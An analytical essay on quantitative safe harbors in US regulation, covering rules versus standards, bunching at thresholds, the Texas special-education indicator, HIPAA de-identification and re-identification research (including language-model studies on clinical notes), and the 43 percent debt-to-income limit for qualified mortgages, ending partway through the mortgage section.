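# Quantitative safe harbors in technology regulation and their use for AI

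## What a quantitative safe harbor is and how it changes behavior

A safe harbor is a legal rule that treats anyone who meets stated conditions as complying with the law, while leaving other ways to comply open. It is quantitative when the conditions include a measurable number, such as a ratio, count or score. US regulators have used quantitative safe harbors, or rules close to them, in mortgage lending, health privacy and hiring, and legislators and researchers have proposed similar thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI). These rules are attractive because a firm can check whether it has done enough before it acts.

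The term "safe harbor" comes from shipping. Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, dates the legal metaphor to the 1950s; before then, US federal judges used the term only for actual harbors. Black's Law Dictionary defines a safe harbor roughly as a provision that shields some defined conduct from liability or penalty. Congress seldom uses the label, and judges and agencies mostly attach it to such provisions later.

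### Safe harbors and their neighbors

Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, has written two articles on how these rules affect behavior. Her simplest example, in *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All*, concerns lobbyists. Suppose the government tells them that nobody will question a meal for a public official if it costs $10 or less. A $14 meal isn't illegal under that rule, but the lobbyist who buys it has to defend it under the general law on gifts to officials. Lawmakers could use the same $10 threshold in several other kinds of rule, with quite different results.

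| Kind of rule | A meal at $8 | A meal at $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only ("no improper gifts") | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts |
| Safe harbor up to $10 | Lawful | Depends on the facts |
| Sure shipwreck above $10 | Depends on the facts | Unlawful |
| Bright-line rule at $10 | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Rebuttable presumption above $10 | Depends on the facts | Unlawful unless the lobbyist proves otherwise |
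| Scope threshold for a reporting duty at $10 | No duty to report | Duty to report |

A standard is a legal test stated in general terms, usually "reasonable care", that a court or agency applies to the facts afterwards. A safe harbor specifies conduct that is certain to be lawful and leaves all other conduct under the standard. Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, contrasts it with a sure shipwreck, which specifies conduct that is certain to be unlawful and also leaves the rest under the standard. A bright-line rule leaves no standard on either side of the line. A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof, but good evidence can still overcome it.

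Scope thresholds are the rules most often confused with safe harbors, because both spare some firms from penalties. A scope threshold determines which companies have a duty, so falling below it shows nothing about how careful a company is. A safe harbor is for companies that already have the duty, and lets them satisfy it by meeting a numerical standard. Several AI laws use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a scope threshold, so a small model is exempt without anyone having found it safe.

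### The case for a number and the case against

Much of the modern discussion in the long-running legal debate over rules and standards starts from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which compares them by cost. A rule usually costs more to write because someone has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use because people have to guess what it requires before they act, and a judge has to decide afterward. If the same question comes up a hundred thousand times a year, answering it once in a rule costs less than answering it case by case. Kaplow adds that people who can find out at low cost how a rule applies to their plans are more likely to act on it than on a standard that gets its content later.

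Using numbers strengthens these advantages. An inspector can check a ratio from a file without hiring an expert, and two firms with the same ratio get the same answer regardless of who their lawyers are. The meaning of verbal harbors also tends to change over time. Davies traces one from 1959, when Congress exempted the garment industry from a ban on agreements between unions and employers to boycott other businesses. Courts later began using a sliding scale to decide which agreements the exemption covered, and in 2003 a federal appeals court held that the exemption gave unions no protection from their separate duty to represent members fairly. It is hard to imagine a similar change in whether 9.80 is less than 10, although people will certainly dispute how to calculate the 9.80.

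The drawback is that the number is nearly always a proxy, a quantity officials measure in place of the harm or care they want to control. Some careless firms will meet the number and some careful ones will miss it, which is the over- and underinclusiveness that Kaplow and others weigh against rules. A safe harbor addresses only the second error, by letting a careful firm that misses the number argue its case under the standard. It still protects careless firms that meet the number, and the people they harm can't use the standard to challenge them.

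*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator who must set one capital requirement for many banks when only the banks know their compliance costs. With a rule, the regulator estimates those costs and fixes the requirement before the banks act. With a standard, the regulator first observes how much capital the banks choose to hold, infers their costs from that, and then sets the requirement. A standard uses more information, but by the time the requirement is set, some banks will have overspent and others will have to make expensive corrections. A bank that is large relative to the market may also hold too little capital on purpose, so that the regulator concludes compliance is costly and sets a lower requirement. This doesn't work under a rule, because the requirement is already fixed. In the model, standards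 do relatively better when compliance costs are very uncertain and later adjustment is cheap.

Equal treatment is a weaker argument for setting one number for every firm than it first looks, because firms with different costs will respond to that number differently.

### Why people gather at the line

Morse expects lobbyists under the $10 harbor to spend $10, "no more and no less." Those who would have bought a $25 dinner cut back to $10 because a meal at that price won't be questioned. Those who would have bought a $4 coffee now know they can safely spend up to $10. Morse's 2016 article is about how these incentives differ from those of a sure shipwreck, which makes any meal above $10 a violation. Under a sure shipwreck, the $25 diners still spend less, but $10 isn't necessarily safe because the standard still applies to a $10 meal. The coffee buyers have no reason to change what they spend.

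A worked example shows how far this can go. Take two firms whose activity could injure other people. Each expects to pay $12 million in liability if it takes no care, and each unit of care cuts that by $1.5 million, so liability reaches zero at 8 units. The firms differ only in what care costs them: $1 million a unit for the first and $2 million a unit for the second. If x is the number of units, their total bills in millions of dollars are:

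- First firm: 1x + (12 − 1.5x) = 12 − 0.5x
- Second firm: 2x + (12 − 1.5x) = 12 + 0.5x

Each unit of care lowers the first firm's total bill, so it takes 8 units and pays $8 million. The second firm takes no care, because each unit would raise its total bill, and it pays $12 million in liability.

Now the legislature adds a safe harbor that exempts any firm with at least 5 units of care from liability. The first firm lowers its care to 5 units, which cost it $5 million. The second firm raises its care from 0 to 5 units, because the $10 million cost is less than the $12 million it would otherwise face.

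The effect on total care depends on the mix of firms. Here the total rises from 8 units to 10. But each low-cost firm gives up 3 units and each high-cost firm adds 5, so total care falls in an industry with more than five low-cost firms for every three high-cost ones. Raising the threshold doesn't always increase total care. Meeting a 7-unit threshold would cost the second firm $14 million, so it would go back to taking no care, while the first would still drop from 8 units to 7. The total would then be 7 units, less than with the 5-unit harbor or with no harbor.

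If liability in the example equals the harm done, then before the harbor the second firm caused $12 million of harm and paid for it. Afterwards each firm causes $4.5 million of harm, $9 million in all, and the victims bear all of it. The second firm also spends $10 million to prevent $7.5 million of harm. The total of care and harm for both firms rises from $20 million to $24 million. As Kotowski and colleagues note in passing, a charge equal to actual harm already leads each firm to the right choice, given its own costs. The case for a harbor therefore has to rest on liability working badly in practice, for example because courts misjudge care, victims can't sue, or firms are so unsure of the law that they abandon useful work. Economists have built fuller models of liability shields for AI developers, but this simple one already shows the incentive to move to the line.

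A sure shipwreck at 5 units would fine any firm below 5 on top of its ordinary liability and leave other firms liable as before. The first firm would keep its 8 units. The second would move up from zero to 5 if the fine were more than $2.5 million, the difference between its $14.5 million bill at 5 units and its $12 million bill at zero. This rule can only raise care, but it gives no firm the certainty that made the safe harbor attractive.

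### Goodhart's law and the search for bunching

The example assumed that each measured unit of care was actual care. Often the authorities can observe only a proxy, which is subject to Goodhart's law. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Before the reward, the measure may well track what it stands for, because nobody has a reason to change one without the other. Afterwards, people look for the cheapest way to meet the measure, which sometimes reduces the harm and otherwise produces compliance on paper only.

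Suppose the two firms can satisfy an auditor with paperwork that costs $200,000 per "unit." Each would buy five units for $1 million and take no care, and the harm would come to $24 million, twice what it was before the harbor existed. The increase would come from the first firm, which used to take full care.

Researchers can look for this kind of response in data. The usual sign is bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or transactions just on the favorable side of a line. Economists developed the method largely by studying income taxes, where taxpayers cluster at points where the tax schedule changes, and have since applied it to regulation, including home loans near a debt-to-income limit. The researcher sorts transactions into narrow bands, sets aside the bands around the line, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many transactions would have fallen near the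 line if the line had made no difference. If the curve predicts 400 loans in the band just inside the limit and 380 in the band just outside, but the records show 700 and 150, there are 300 more loans than expected inside and 230 fewer outside. This suggests that most of the extra loans would otherwise have been just outside the limit.

The estimate depends on that imagined distribution without the line, which nobody ever observes. Researchers often choose the width of the excluded window by eye, and people who aim for a limit frequently miss it by a little, which spreads the cluster out. Clusters also form at round numbers without a legal limit, as when many lunches cost $10. A cluster alone doesn't show whether behavior improved. In the two-firm example, both firms end up at exactly 5, one having become more careful and the other less. In the paperwork version, both firms also appear at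 5. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know where the firms started and have a separate measure of harm.

### Collateral harm and the Texas 8.5 percent

Safe harbors can also harm people who fall outside them, when others treat the harbor's limit as the legal limit. Morse (2025) calls this collateral harm in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*. She thinks it is especially likely when an intermediary, such as an employer or a school district, applies the harbor to someone else, and she gives three reasons why intermediaries apply it too rigidly.

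People may rely on a safe harbor's test alone because looking more closely takes extra work. More than a million US employers a year use E-Verify, a federal database for checking whether a new hire may legally work. An employer who used it escapes penalties even if the employee turns out to be ineligible. The law also lets people prove their status with other documents, but checking those takes time and trained staff, so some employers may refuse anyone the database doesn't confirm. A person who changed their name, or whose name a clerk misspelled, can lose the job.

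How an organization meets a safe harbor can also depend on who is able to complain. In the 1990s the US Department of Education told colleges that it would consider their sports programs nondiscriminatory if the proportions of male and female athletes were close to those of the student body. The rule encouraged colleges to add places for women, but some also cut men's teams, usually ones like wrestling and gymnastics that brought in no revenue and had few powerful supporters. Morse told the University of Texas School of Law that no college cut its football team.

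Her remaining reason is aversion to risk and uncertainty, for which there is unusually good evidence from Texas. Federal law requires states to find, evaluate and educate every child with a disability who needs special education, and it sets no limit on how many there may be. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency, which oversees the state's school districts, introduced a monitoring system that compared each district's share of students in special education with a figure of 8.5 percent. According to the U.S. Department of Education (2018), by 2016 a district at or under 8.5 percent scored 0, the best result; up to 11 percent scored 1, up to 15 percent scored 2, and anything higher scored 3. The state agency said that only a 3 could bring intervention by itself, and that a 2 mattered only if a district was also doing badly on other measures. Under these rules as written, a district at 10 percent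 had very little to fear. A district at 4 percent might well have been missing children who needed special education, but it got the same 0 as a district at 8.5 percent.

People still disagree about whether to call the 8.5 percent figure a cap. Texas ERC (2025) describes it as one. Texas Public Radio (2016) reported that the state agency denied any cap existed and called claims of fines and monitoring visits for districts above 8.5 percent "entirely false." Education Week (2016) reported the state's position that the figure was a guideline, but also reported accounts from district officials who had treated it as a limit. The case is useful because districts reacted strongly even though the formal consequences near the line seem to have been mild.

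Ballis and Heath (2021), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, found that only 9 percent of districts met the special-education enrollment thresholds when the system began. The share of students in special education had been flat for five years, but it then fell by 4.5 percentage points in the average district, and fell most in the districts furthest above the threshold. Even districts facing minimal sanctions reduced enrollment. Some teachers and administrators believed the threshold was national policy based on scientific research.

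Federal investigators who visited twelve districts found written plans to reduce the number of students in special education. One district sent every request for an evaluation to its central office for review and listed "decreased SPED [special education] representation" as the goal. The share of its students in special education fell from 12.5 percent in 2005 to 9.8 percent in 2012. A superintendent in another district told the investigators that he "leans on the administrators" when the numbers are too high, because the school board leans on him. Schools kept struggling children in classroom support programs, sometimes for years, when they should have evaluated them. The investigators saw no evidence that the districts had been enrolling children who didn't qualify.

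Sources differ on how far the statewide share of students in special education fell. Morse reports a fall from 11.7 to 8.6 percent, the U.S. Department of Education from 11.6 to 8.6, and Ballis and Heath from 13 to 8.5. The enrollment counts in the department's letter give 11.8 percent for 2003–04 and 8.9 percent for 2016–17. If the share had stayed at its 2003–04 level, about 153,000 more children would have been in special education in 2016–17. That is close to the Houston Chronicle's estimate, which the public radio station WFDD cited, that around 150,000 children had gone without services.

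Ballis and Heath also followed about 227,000 children who were already in special education in fifth grade. They compared districts that started far above 8.5 percent with districts that started closer to it, across age groups with more or less time under the policy. In the average district, full exposure to the policy made a child 3.7 percentage points more likely to lose services, 2.0 points less likely to finish high school and 1.2 points less likely to enroll in college. Among children who lost services because of the policy, mostly those with milder disabilities, the estimated drop in high school completion was 51.9 points. Ballis and Heath note that part of this drop may reflect graduation rules, since special-education students could get out of the state exit exam, but they doubt that this explains most of it. However, Ballis, Dieckmann and Rosa (2025), in *Sibling Spillovers and Special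 Education Access*, found better long-run outcomes for general-education siblings of children who were more likely to lose services, probably because parents shifted their time and money.

The federal department concluded in January 2018 that the indicator had caused the statewide decline and that Texas had broken federal law. That seems right, because the timing fits, the declines were largest where the pressure was greatest, and the districts put their intentions in writing. Texas had dropped the measure by then. A May 2017 state law forbids scoring districts solely on the number or percentage of children in special education, and enrollment in these programs rose quickly after the change.

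A child in that position could sue the district for illegally refusing services. Morse thinks people can often sue intermediaries in this way, and can sometimes sue the government too. She would have courts strike down a safe harbor when it produces an illegal result that the lawmaker intended or controlled. Where the intermediary has broken no law, she suggests asking it to apply the harbor more flexibly. That depends on someone at the district or company being willing to take a small risk for an outsider.

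## Health data: the HIPAA list of identifiers and the 20,000-person rule

The Privacy Rule, the main privacy regulation under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), contains a safe harbor that a clerk can apply with a checklist and a census table. The rule limits how hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their contractors share information about identifiable patients. The limits end once an organization has de-identified the data, meaning it has removed enough detail that the data no longer points to particular people. The organization may then sell the data or post it online, and recipients don't have to sign anything.

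The standard in 45 CFR 164.514 requires that the data not identify anyone and that the organization have no reasonable basis to believe it could. An organization can meet this standard by removing every identifier on a list (the Safe Harbor method) or by getting an expert to approve the data.

### The list and the expert

Under Safe Harbor the organization removes 18 kinds of identifier, covering the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

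- names
- every geographic unit smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postal code) if all the ZIP codes starting with those digits together contain more than 20,000 people; otherwise the digits become 000
- every part of a date about the patient except the year, and every age over 89 (including years that reveal one), although a single group for "90 or older" is allowed
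- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The organization must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use what remains, alone or with other information, to identify a patient.

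Under the expert route, which has no list of identifiers, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and must document the analysis. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the Privacy Rule, declines to put a number on "very small" in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), because the risk from the same file depends on who receives it. The expert needs no particular degree. Some experts set an end date for their approval because computers improve and more outside data becomes available.

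Experts often use k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least k people on the features an outsider might know. HHS illustrates k = 2 with four patients aged 15, 21, 36 and 91. Removing sex, shortening ZIP codes and replacing ages with "under 30" and "over 30" leaves two matching pairs. HHS sets no general value for k. If both people in a pair have diabetes, however, an outsider still learns their diagnosis without knowing which record is whose.

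HHS reads "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital has actual knowledge if a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, or if the patient's multiple birth was in the news. It also has it if the researcher receiving the data would recognize a relative's unusual series of operations, or if the hospital has learned that the recipient has a way to identify patients. Knowing about published re-identification studies isn't enough. HHS says that expecting hospitals to assume every recipient can re-identify patients would defeat the purpose of a simple method.

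That is a reasonable way to keep the method simple, but it gives hospitals a reason not to test their own data. If a test finds an identifiable patient, the hospital can no longer rely on Safe Harbor for that data as it stands, though it could have if it had never run the test.

### Where 20,000 came from

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and compared it with hospital data available to researchers with the names removed. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022) recounts that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to link the two, and that Sweeney mailed the state's governor, William Weld, his own medical records. The case had already shaped the regulation when *The "Re-identification"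 of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) argued that the match was less certain than the story suggests, because the voter list left out many residents and the press had already covered Weld's hospital stay.

HHS's first proposal, in 1999, allowed no geographic detail below the state. Researchers who study local patterns of disease objected, and the final rule in 2000 allowed three-digit ZIP codes. The Census Bureau required areas of at least 100,000 people when it released individual records. To justify a lower threshold, HHS relied on two simulation studies of how many people in an area have a unique combination of given characteristics. With six demographic variables, enlarging the area beyond about 20,000 people added little protection. With nine variables and 25,000 people, 25 percent of records were unique, and dropping occupation alone reduced that to 10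 percent.

HHS said it chose a threshold of 20,000 people because it believed few demographic variables would remain after an organization removed the listed identifiers. But the rule doesn't limit how many other variables a file may contain.

The 20,000-person threshold makes no difference in most of the country, where the protection comes from the size of the three-digit ZIP code areas. Krzyzanowski and Manson found that the average area had 397,372 people in 2020 and that just over 91 percent of areas had more than 60,000. Using the 2000 census, HHS listed 17 areas with 20,000 people or fewer, and there are now 13.

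### The arithmetic, and what a rare diagnosis does to it

If the residents of an area are spread evenly across 80 one-year age groups and two sexes, an area of 20,000 has 125 people of each age and sex. Full birth dates would divide each of these groups by another 365, leaving about 0.34 people per birth date and sex. The table gives the expected number of residents who fit each description, in the smallest area the rule allows and in an average one.

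| Details in the record | Area of 20,000 | Area of 397,372 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year and sex | 125 | 2,484 |
| Full birth date and sex | 0.34 | 6.8 |
| Birth year, sex and a diagnosis that 1 person in 10,000 has | 0.0125 | 0.25 |

If the expected number of other residents with a patient's birth date and sex is 0.34, the patient has about a 71 percent chance of being the only one. Removing the day and month of birth therefore makes patients in small areas much harder to single out. Real populations are less evenly spread across ages than this calculation assumes, with few people at the oldest ages, so the rule groups everyone over 89. HHS cites an estimate that birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent of US residents. Barth-Jones (2020) lists estimates of 87, 63 and 28 percent for full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

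The last row shows the weakness of the list, which omits diagnoses because health data would be of little use without them. In the smaller area, a patient with the rare disease is almost certainly the only person who fits the record, and even in the average area the chance of being the only one is about 78 percent. A neighbor who knows about the disease could find the record and read everything else in it, perhaps including a psychiatric history.

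HHS points out that to name the patient behind a unique record, an outsider also needs a source that connects names with the same details. Few public sources connect names with diagnoses, but news reports sometimes do. Sweeney, in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, used newspaper stories about hospital visits to find the matching record in Washington State's hospital data 43 percent of the time, and the state then tightened its release. That data wasn't held to the Safe Harbor list. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018), repeated the test in Maine and Vermont and also measured what difference the list would have made. In Maine, 28.3 percent of the names in news stories matched a single hospitalization, and 3.2 percent still did after the team cut the data back to the Safe Harbor standard. In Vermont the figure fell from 34 to 10.6 percent. The list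 clearly helped, though a one-in-ten chance is hard to call very small. But people whose accidents make the news are much easier to find than most patients.

### Why the measured risks run from 0.01 to 25 percent

Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated the risk for hypothetical data sets in every US state. Between 0.01 and 0.25 percent of a state's population would be unique on the demographic details that Safe Harbor leaves in. For a "limited data set", which keeps full dates and five-digit ZIP codes but is available to researchers only under a signed agreement, the range was 10 to 60 percent. The risk fell in many states when they considered what someone could do with real voter lists, partly because the lists vary so much in availability. HHS notes that North Carolina gave its list away, while Wisconsin charged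 more than $15,000.

In *Harder Than You Think*, Kwok and Lafky (2011) tried to re-identify the patients in about 15,000 hospital records that met the HIPAA standard. They looked for the patients in a commercial database and checked the matches against the true identities. They had matched two records correctly, or 0.013 percent of the total.

Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (2017), found a re-identification rate almost two thousand times higher. Their data came from a 2006 study of air and dust in 50 California homes. HIPAA didn't cover the study, but the study's researchers wanted to know whether the Safe Harbor list would make the data safe to share. The team split into scorers, who held the names and addresses, and attackers, who saw only the redacted data. The attackers linked housing details to property records and lists of residents.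 In one community, Atchison Village, they correctly named 8 of 32 participants, or 25 percent, and found the addresses of 9. When the scorers replaced exact birth years, which Safe Harbor allows, with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the attackers could name only one participant.

Much of the gap comes from differences in what the files contained. The two earlier studies used only demographic details such as age and sex. The household survey had 256 fields, including the number and type of rooms and the year the participant moved in. Property records contain some of the same facts. HHS had based its threshold on about six variables.

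The risk of re-identification also depends on how many people a record could belong to. The survey file contained no ZIP codes, but the researchers had already named the three communities in their publications, and their published results helped the attackers match records to communities. Participants in Atchison Village were therefore hidden among 450 homes instead of 20,000 people or more. The studies also measure different things. Benitez and Malin's figure is the share of people who could in principle be singled out, while the other two count names that turned out to be correct. With a sample of only 32 people, the 25 percent result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 43 percent.

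I would not read any of these figures as the risk of Safe Harbor data in general.

The 0.013 percent figure is for ordinary hospital records with few demographic details, while the 25 percent figure is for a detailed survey of a small place that outsiders could identify.

People have long disputed what this evidence means. An HHS official told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that the department knew of few cases in which anyone had re-identified data that met the HIPAA standard, and that critics kept citing data that had met no standard. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011) similarly argues that an attack on badly prepared data is little evidence of how well proper de-identification works. Sweeney answered that nobody had rigorously tested Safe Harbor data. Both points seem fair. But the shortage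 of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since someone who identified patients for profit would have no reason to announce it.

### Clinical notes and language models

The studies above used tables, where a hospital can delete the column of names. But much of a medical record is free text that doctors and nurses write, and the Safe Harbor list applies there too. HHS says an organization must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, if it is recognizable as one. The organization must remove other revealing details only if it has actual knowledge that they could identify the patient. HHS acknowledges that a doctor's account of a patient's life may make the patient easy to identify.

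Hospitals have too many notes to remove identifiers by hand, so they use software, which misses some. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which one trained model found 39 percent of the names, while dictionary-based tools found 97 percent. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that the software missed identifiers that were also missing from the reference answers used to grade it. A hospital can therefore wrongly believe it has removed every identifier on the list.

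Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, tested whether a language model could match de-identified notes to patients. They used notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and a database of several thousand patient profiles. After the best of three de-identification tools had masked over 20 percent of the text, the model still picked the right patient for 9 percent of the notes. However, the team had deliberately chosen notes with many identifying details, and the model had the patients' demographic profiles to match against. In one successful match, the note still gave the patient's age, sex and city, and a city is on the Safe Harbor list. Some of the matches therefore reflect failures to apply the rule rather than a weakness in it.

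Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, aimed more directly at the rule. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed identifiers with a widely used tool. They then trained a language model to predict six facts about each patient or note: sex, borough, the note's year and month, insurance type, and whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area. It did better than chance on all six, and got sex right more than 99.7 percent of the time. (Safe Harbor allows sex and year to stay in, so recovering those two breaks nothing.)

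The team scored the model's predictions of a patient's borough on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 82.78 with the original notes and 78.35 with the identifiers removed, so removing them only slightly reduced what it could infer. With only the diagnosis, it scored 58.57. Illness varies by neighborhood, so a diagnosis gives some information about the borough whichever identifiers are removed.

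Identifying individuals was much harder. When the team used the predictions to search a patient database, the chance of picking the right person was at most 0.34 percent, compared with 0.0091 percent for an attacker who always guessed the most common values. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the higher rate would expose about 170 people in a research database of intensive care patients. They also apply it to all 278 million urban US residents and get more than 800,000. This second estimate is much less convincing because the test involved about 17,000 patients. In a larger population, each set of predictions would fit many more people, so the chance of picking the right one would fall.

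There are also reasons to expect higher risks. Both teams used models with well under a billion parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, and neither let the model search the web for a patient's hobbies or job. Jiang and colleagues' attacker also chose at random among the people who fit, which a real attacker wouldn't have to do. HHS's list hasn't changed since it was written, though someone can now infer more from the text that remains after the listed identifiers are removed.

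### What the rule achieved and what a stronger guarantee would change

Safe Harbor lets researchers remove the riskiest details from a table without special software or statistical training. Comparisons by Benitez and Malin and by Yoo and colleagues suggest that this substantially reduces the risk of re-identification. Sweeney and colleagues note that university review boards sometimes consider Safe Harbor as a benchmark for research data that HIPAA doesn't cover, even though such data may contain hundreds of fields.

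Most organizations seem to prefer the safe harbor to expert determination, as one would expect when the alternative is a vague standard. Krzyzanowski and Manson call the safe harbor the de facto standard and say that expert determination is not often used. They attribute this to vague documentation requirements and the pressure on the expert who has to certify the data. They give no count, however, and the regulation doesn't require organizations to report which method they chose. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) adds that a method set by law lowers an organization's legal and reputational risk.

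The preference makes some research harder. Three-digit ZIP code areas are too large for most disease maps, and Krzyzanowski and Manson describe a study in which using them to distribute masks in a pandemic would have left some communities with too many and others with too few. Some researchers share less than the law allows because they are unsure what it means, a mild case of the collateral harm described earlier. Others have combined five-digit ZIP codes until the total population reached 20,000, which the rule doesn't permit. An expert can sometimes make the data both more useful and safer, for example by allowing more exact ages but making other information less exact. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes how one team released detailed insurance claims for a public prediction contest while keeping the estimated re-identification risk at or below that of Safe Harbor.

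Differential privacy would change what the number measures. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what an organization publishes. A randomized procedure M satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. A hospital could meet the 0.1 level by adding random noise with an average error of 10 to a count of patients. A count of 2,000 would still be useful, but if only two patients had a rare disease, the noise that protects them would also make the count useless for studying them.

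Unlike a list of identifiers, this limit holds no matter what else the recipient knows or how good language models become. But the ε values of separate releases add up, so ten releases at 0.1 can use as much of the allowance as one at 1. The limit also doesn't hide facts about groups, so a model could still learn that a diagnosis is more common in one borough. It can't be used to certify a doctor's note with the names blacked out, because it applies to procedures that add randomness, such as those that produce statistics or artificial records. A regulator who wrote it into a safe harbor would still have to choose ε, and so decide openly how much risk patients should bear in exchange for more accurate research.

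## Home loans: the debt-to-income limit for qualified mortgages

The effects of a safe harbor are easier to trace in mortgage lending than in health privacy. From 2014, a US lender could protect itself from certain lawsuits by keeping a borrower's debt payments at or below 43 percent of income. Because lenders record this percentage for most loans, economists could compare what happened above and below the limit. In 2020, the agency that set the limit decided to replace it.

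### The duty to check and the loans that satisfy it

On average, 3.6 percent of US mortgages made between 2000 and 2004 fell at least 60 days behind within two years. For mortgages made in 2007, the figure was 14.4 percent. Both figures come from the *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of mortgage rules. When so many borrowers miss payments so early, some of them probably could never afford the loan.

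Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which bars a lender from making a home loan unless it has reasonably and in good faith determined, from verified and documented information, that the borrower can repay. If a lender violates this standard, the borrower can sue for damages within three years and can raise the violation as a defense against foreclosure at any time. The CFPB expected damages to average almost $30,000 in an early lawsuit and more than $50,000 in a foreclosure case.

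A lender that would rather not argue about what is reasonable can make a "qualified mortgage" instead. Congress wrote the limits on the loan itself and left the test of the borrower's finances to the CFPB, as the Center for Responsible Lending's *A Smarter Qualified Mortgage* (2019) explains. From January 2014 the main conditions were:

- regular payments that pay off the whole loan within 30 years, with no interest-only period and no large final payment
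- points and fees (the upfront charges) of at most 3 percent of the loan, with more room for loans under $100,000
- total monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, of at most 43 percent of the borrower's monthly income before tax

The loan's price then determined how much protection the lender got. The law compares the annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest and most upfront costs, with the average prime offer rate, an estimate of what borrowers with good credit pay for a similar loan. If the APR was less than 1.5 percentage points above that rate, the lender had a safe harbor, and a borrower's claim failed once the lender showed that the loan qualified. If the gap was 1.5 points or more, the lender had only a rebuttable presumption, which the borrower could challenge.

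Lenders could still legally make loans to borrowers with debt-to-income ratios above 43 percent, but they had to consider eight factors, including that ratio, employment and credit history, and be ready to defend their decision in court.

### One borrower at 43.75 percent

Take a borrower who earns $8,000 a month and wants a 30-year loan of $420,000 at 4 percent. The loan payment is $2,005, and property tax and insurance add $595. The borrower also pays $450 a month on a car and $450 on student loans. The total is $3,500, or 43.75 percent of income. To qualify, the borrower has to bring it down to $3,440, and there are several ways to do that:

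- Borrowing about $12,600 less saves $60 a month and brings the ratio to 43 percent.
- Documenting another $140 of monthly income, perhaps from overtime, also brings it to 43 percent.
- Paying off the car with savings brings it to 38.1 percent.
- Switching to an adjustable-rate loan that the lender assesses at 3 percent brings it to 40.8 percent.

Only the smaller loan clearly makes the borrower safer. The borrower was already earning the overtime, and someone who has emptied a savings account to pay off a car has less to fall back on after losing a job. The adjustable rate could rise until the payments exceed those on the fixed loan. Choosing an adjustable rate was a realistic option in January 2014, when the rate lenders used to assess a typical adjustable loan was about one percentage point below the average fixed rate.

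### Why the limit missed most of the market

The same borrower also had an easier way to get a qualified mortgage. The CFPB had exempted from the 43 percent limit any loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy, as long as it had none of the banned features. These two companies, which the federal government took control of in 2008, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. They buy loans only up to a certain size, which was $417,000 in most of the country in 2014. If the borrower had borrowed $3,000 less, the lender could have had its safe harbor even with a ratio above 43 percent.

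The CFPB created the exemption because it feared that lenders would otherwise cut back sharply. The exemption would end in January 2021 or when the two companies left government control. Until then, the 43 percent limit applied mainly to "jumbo" loans, which were too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made up about 5 percent of the market in 2014. Loans insured by federal agencies, another 36 percent of the market, qualified separately. The CFPB estimates that 97 to 99 percent of the loans made in 2013 would have met at least one definition of a qualified mortgage.

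So for most borrowers the effective limit was the one the two companies set, usually 45 percent. The CFPB had expected their share of the market to shrink as private investors returned, but it stayed high. The exemption did help researchers, because it left a large group of similar loans that the CFPB's limit didn't cover.

### What lenders did at the line

In *Regulating Household Leverage* (2019), DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon used the exempt loans as a comparison group. Their sample had about 1.2 million fixed-rate, 30-year home-purchase loans from 2010 to 2015, including more than 140,000 jumbo loans. They compared jumbo loans with debt-to-income ratios above and below 43 percent, before and after January 2014, and then checked whether the exempt loans had changed in the same way.

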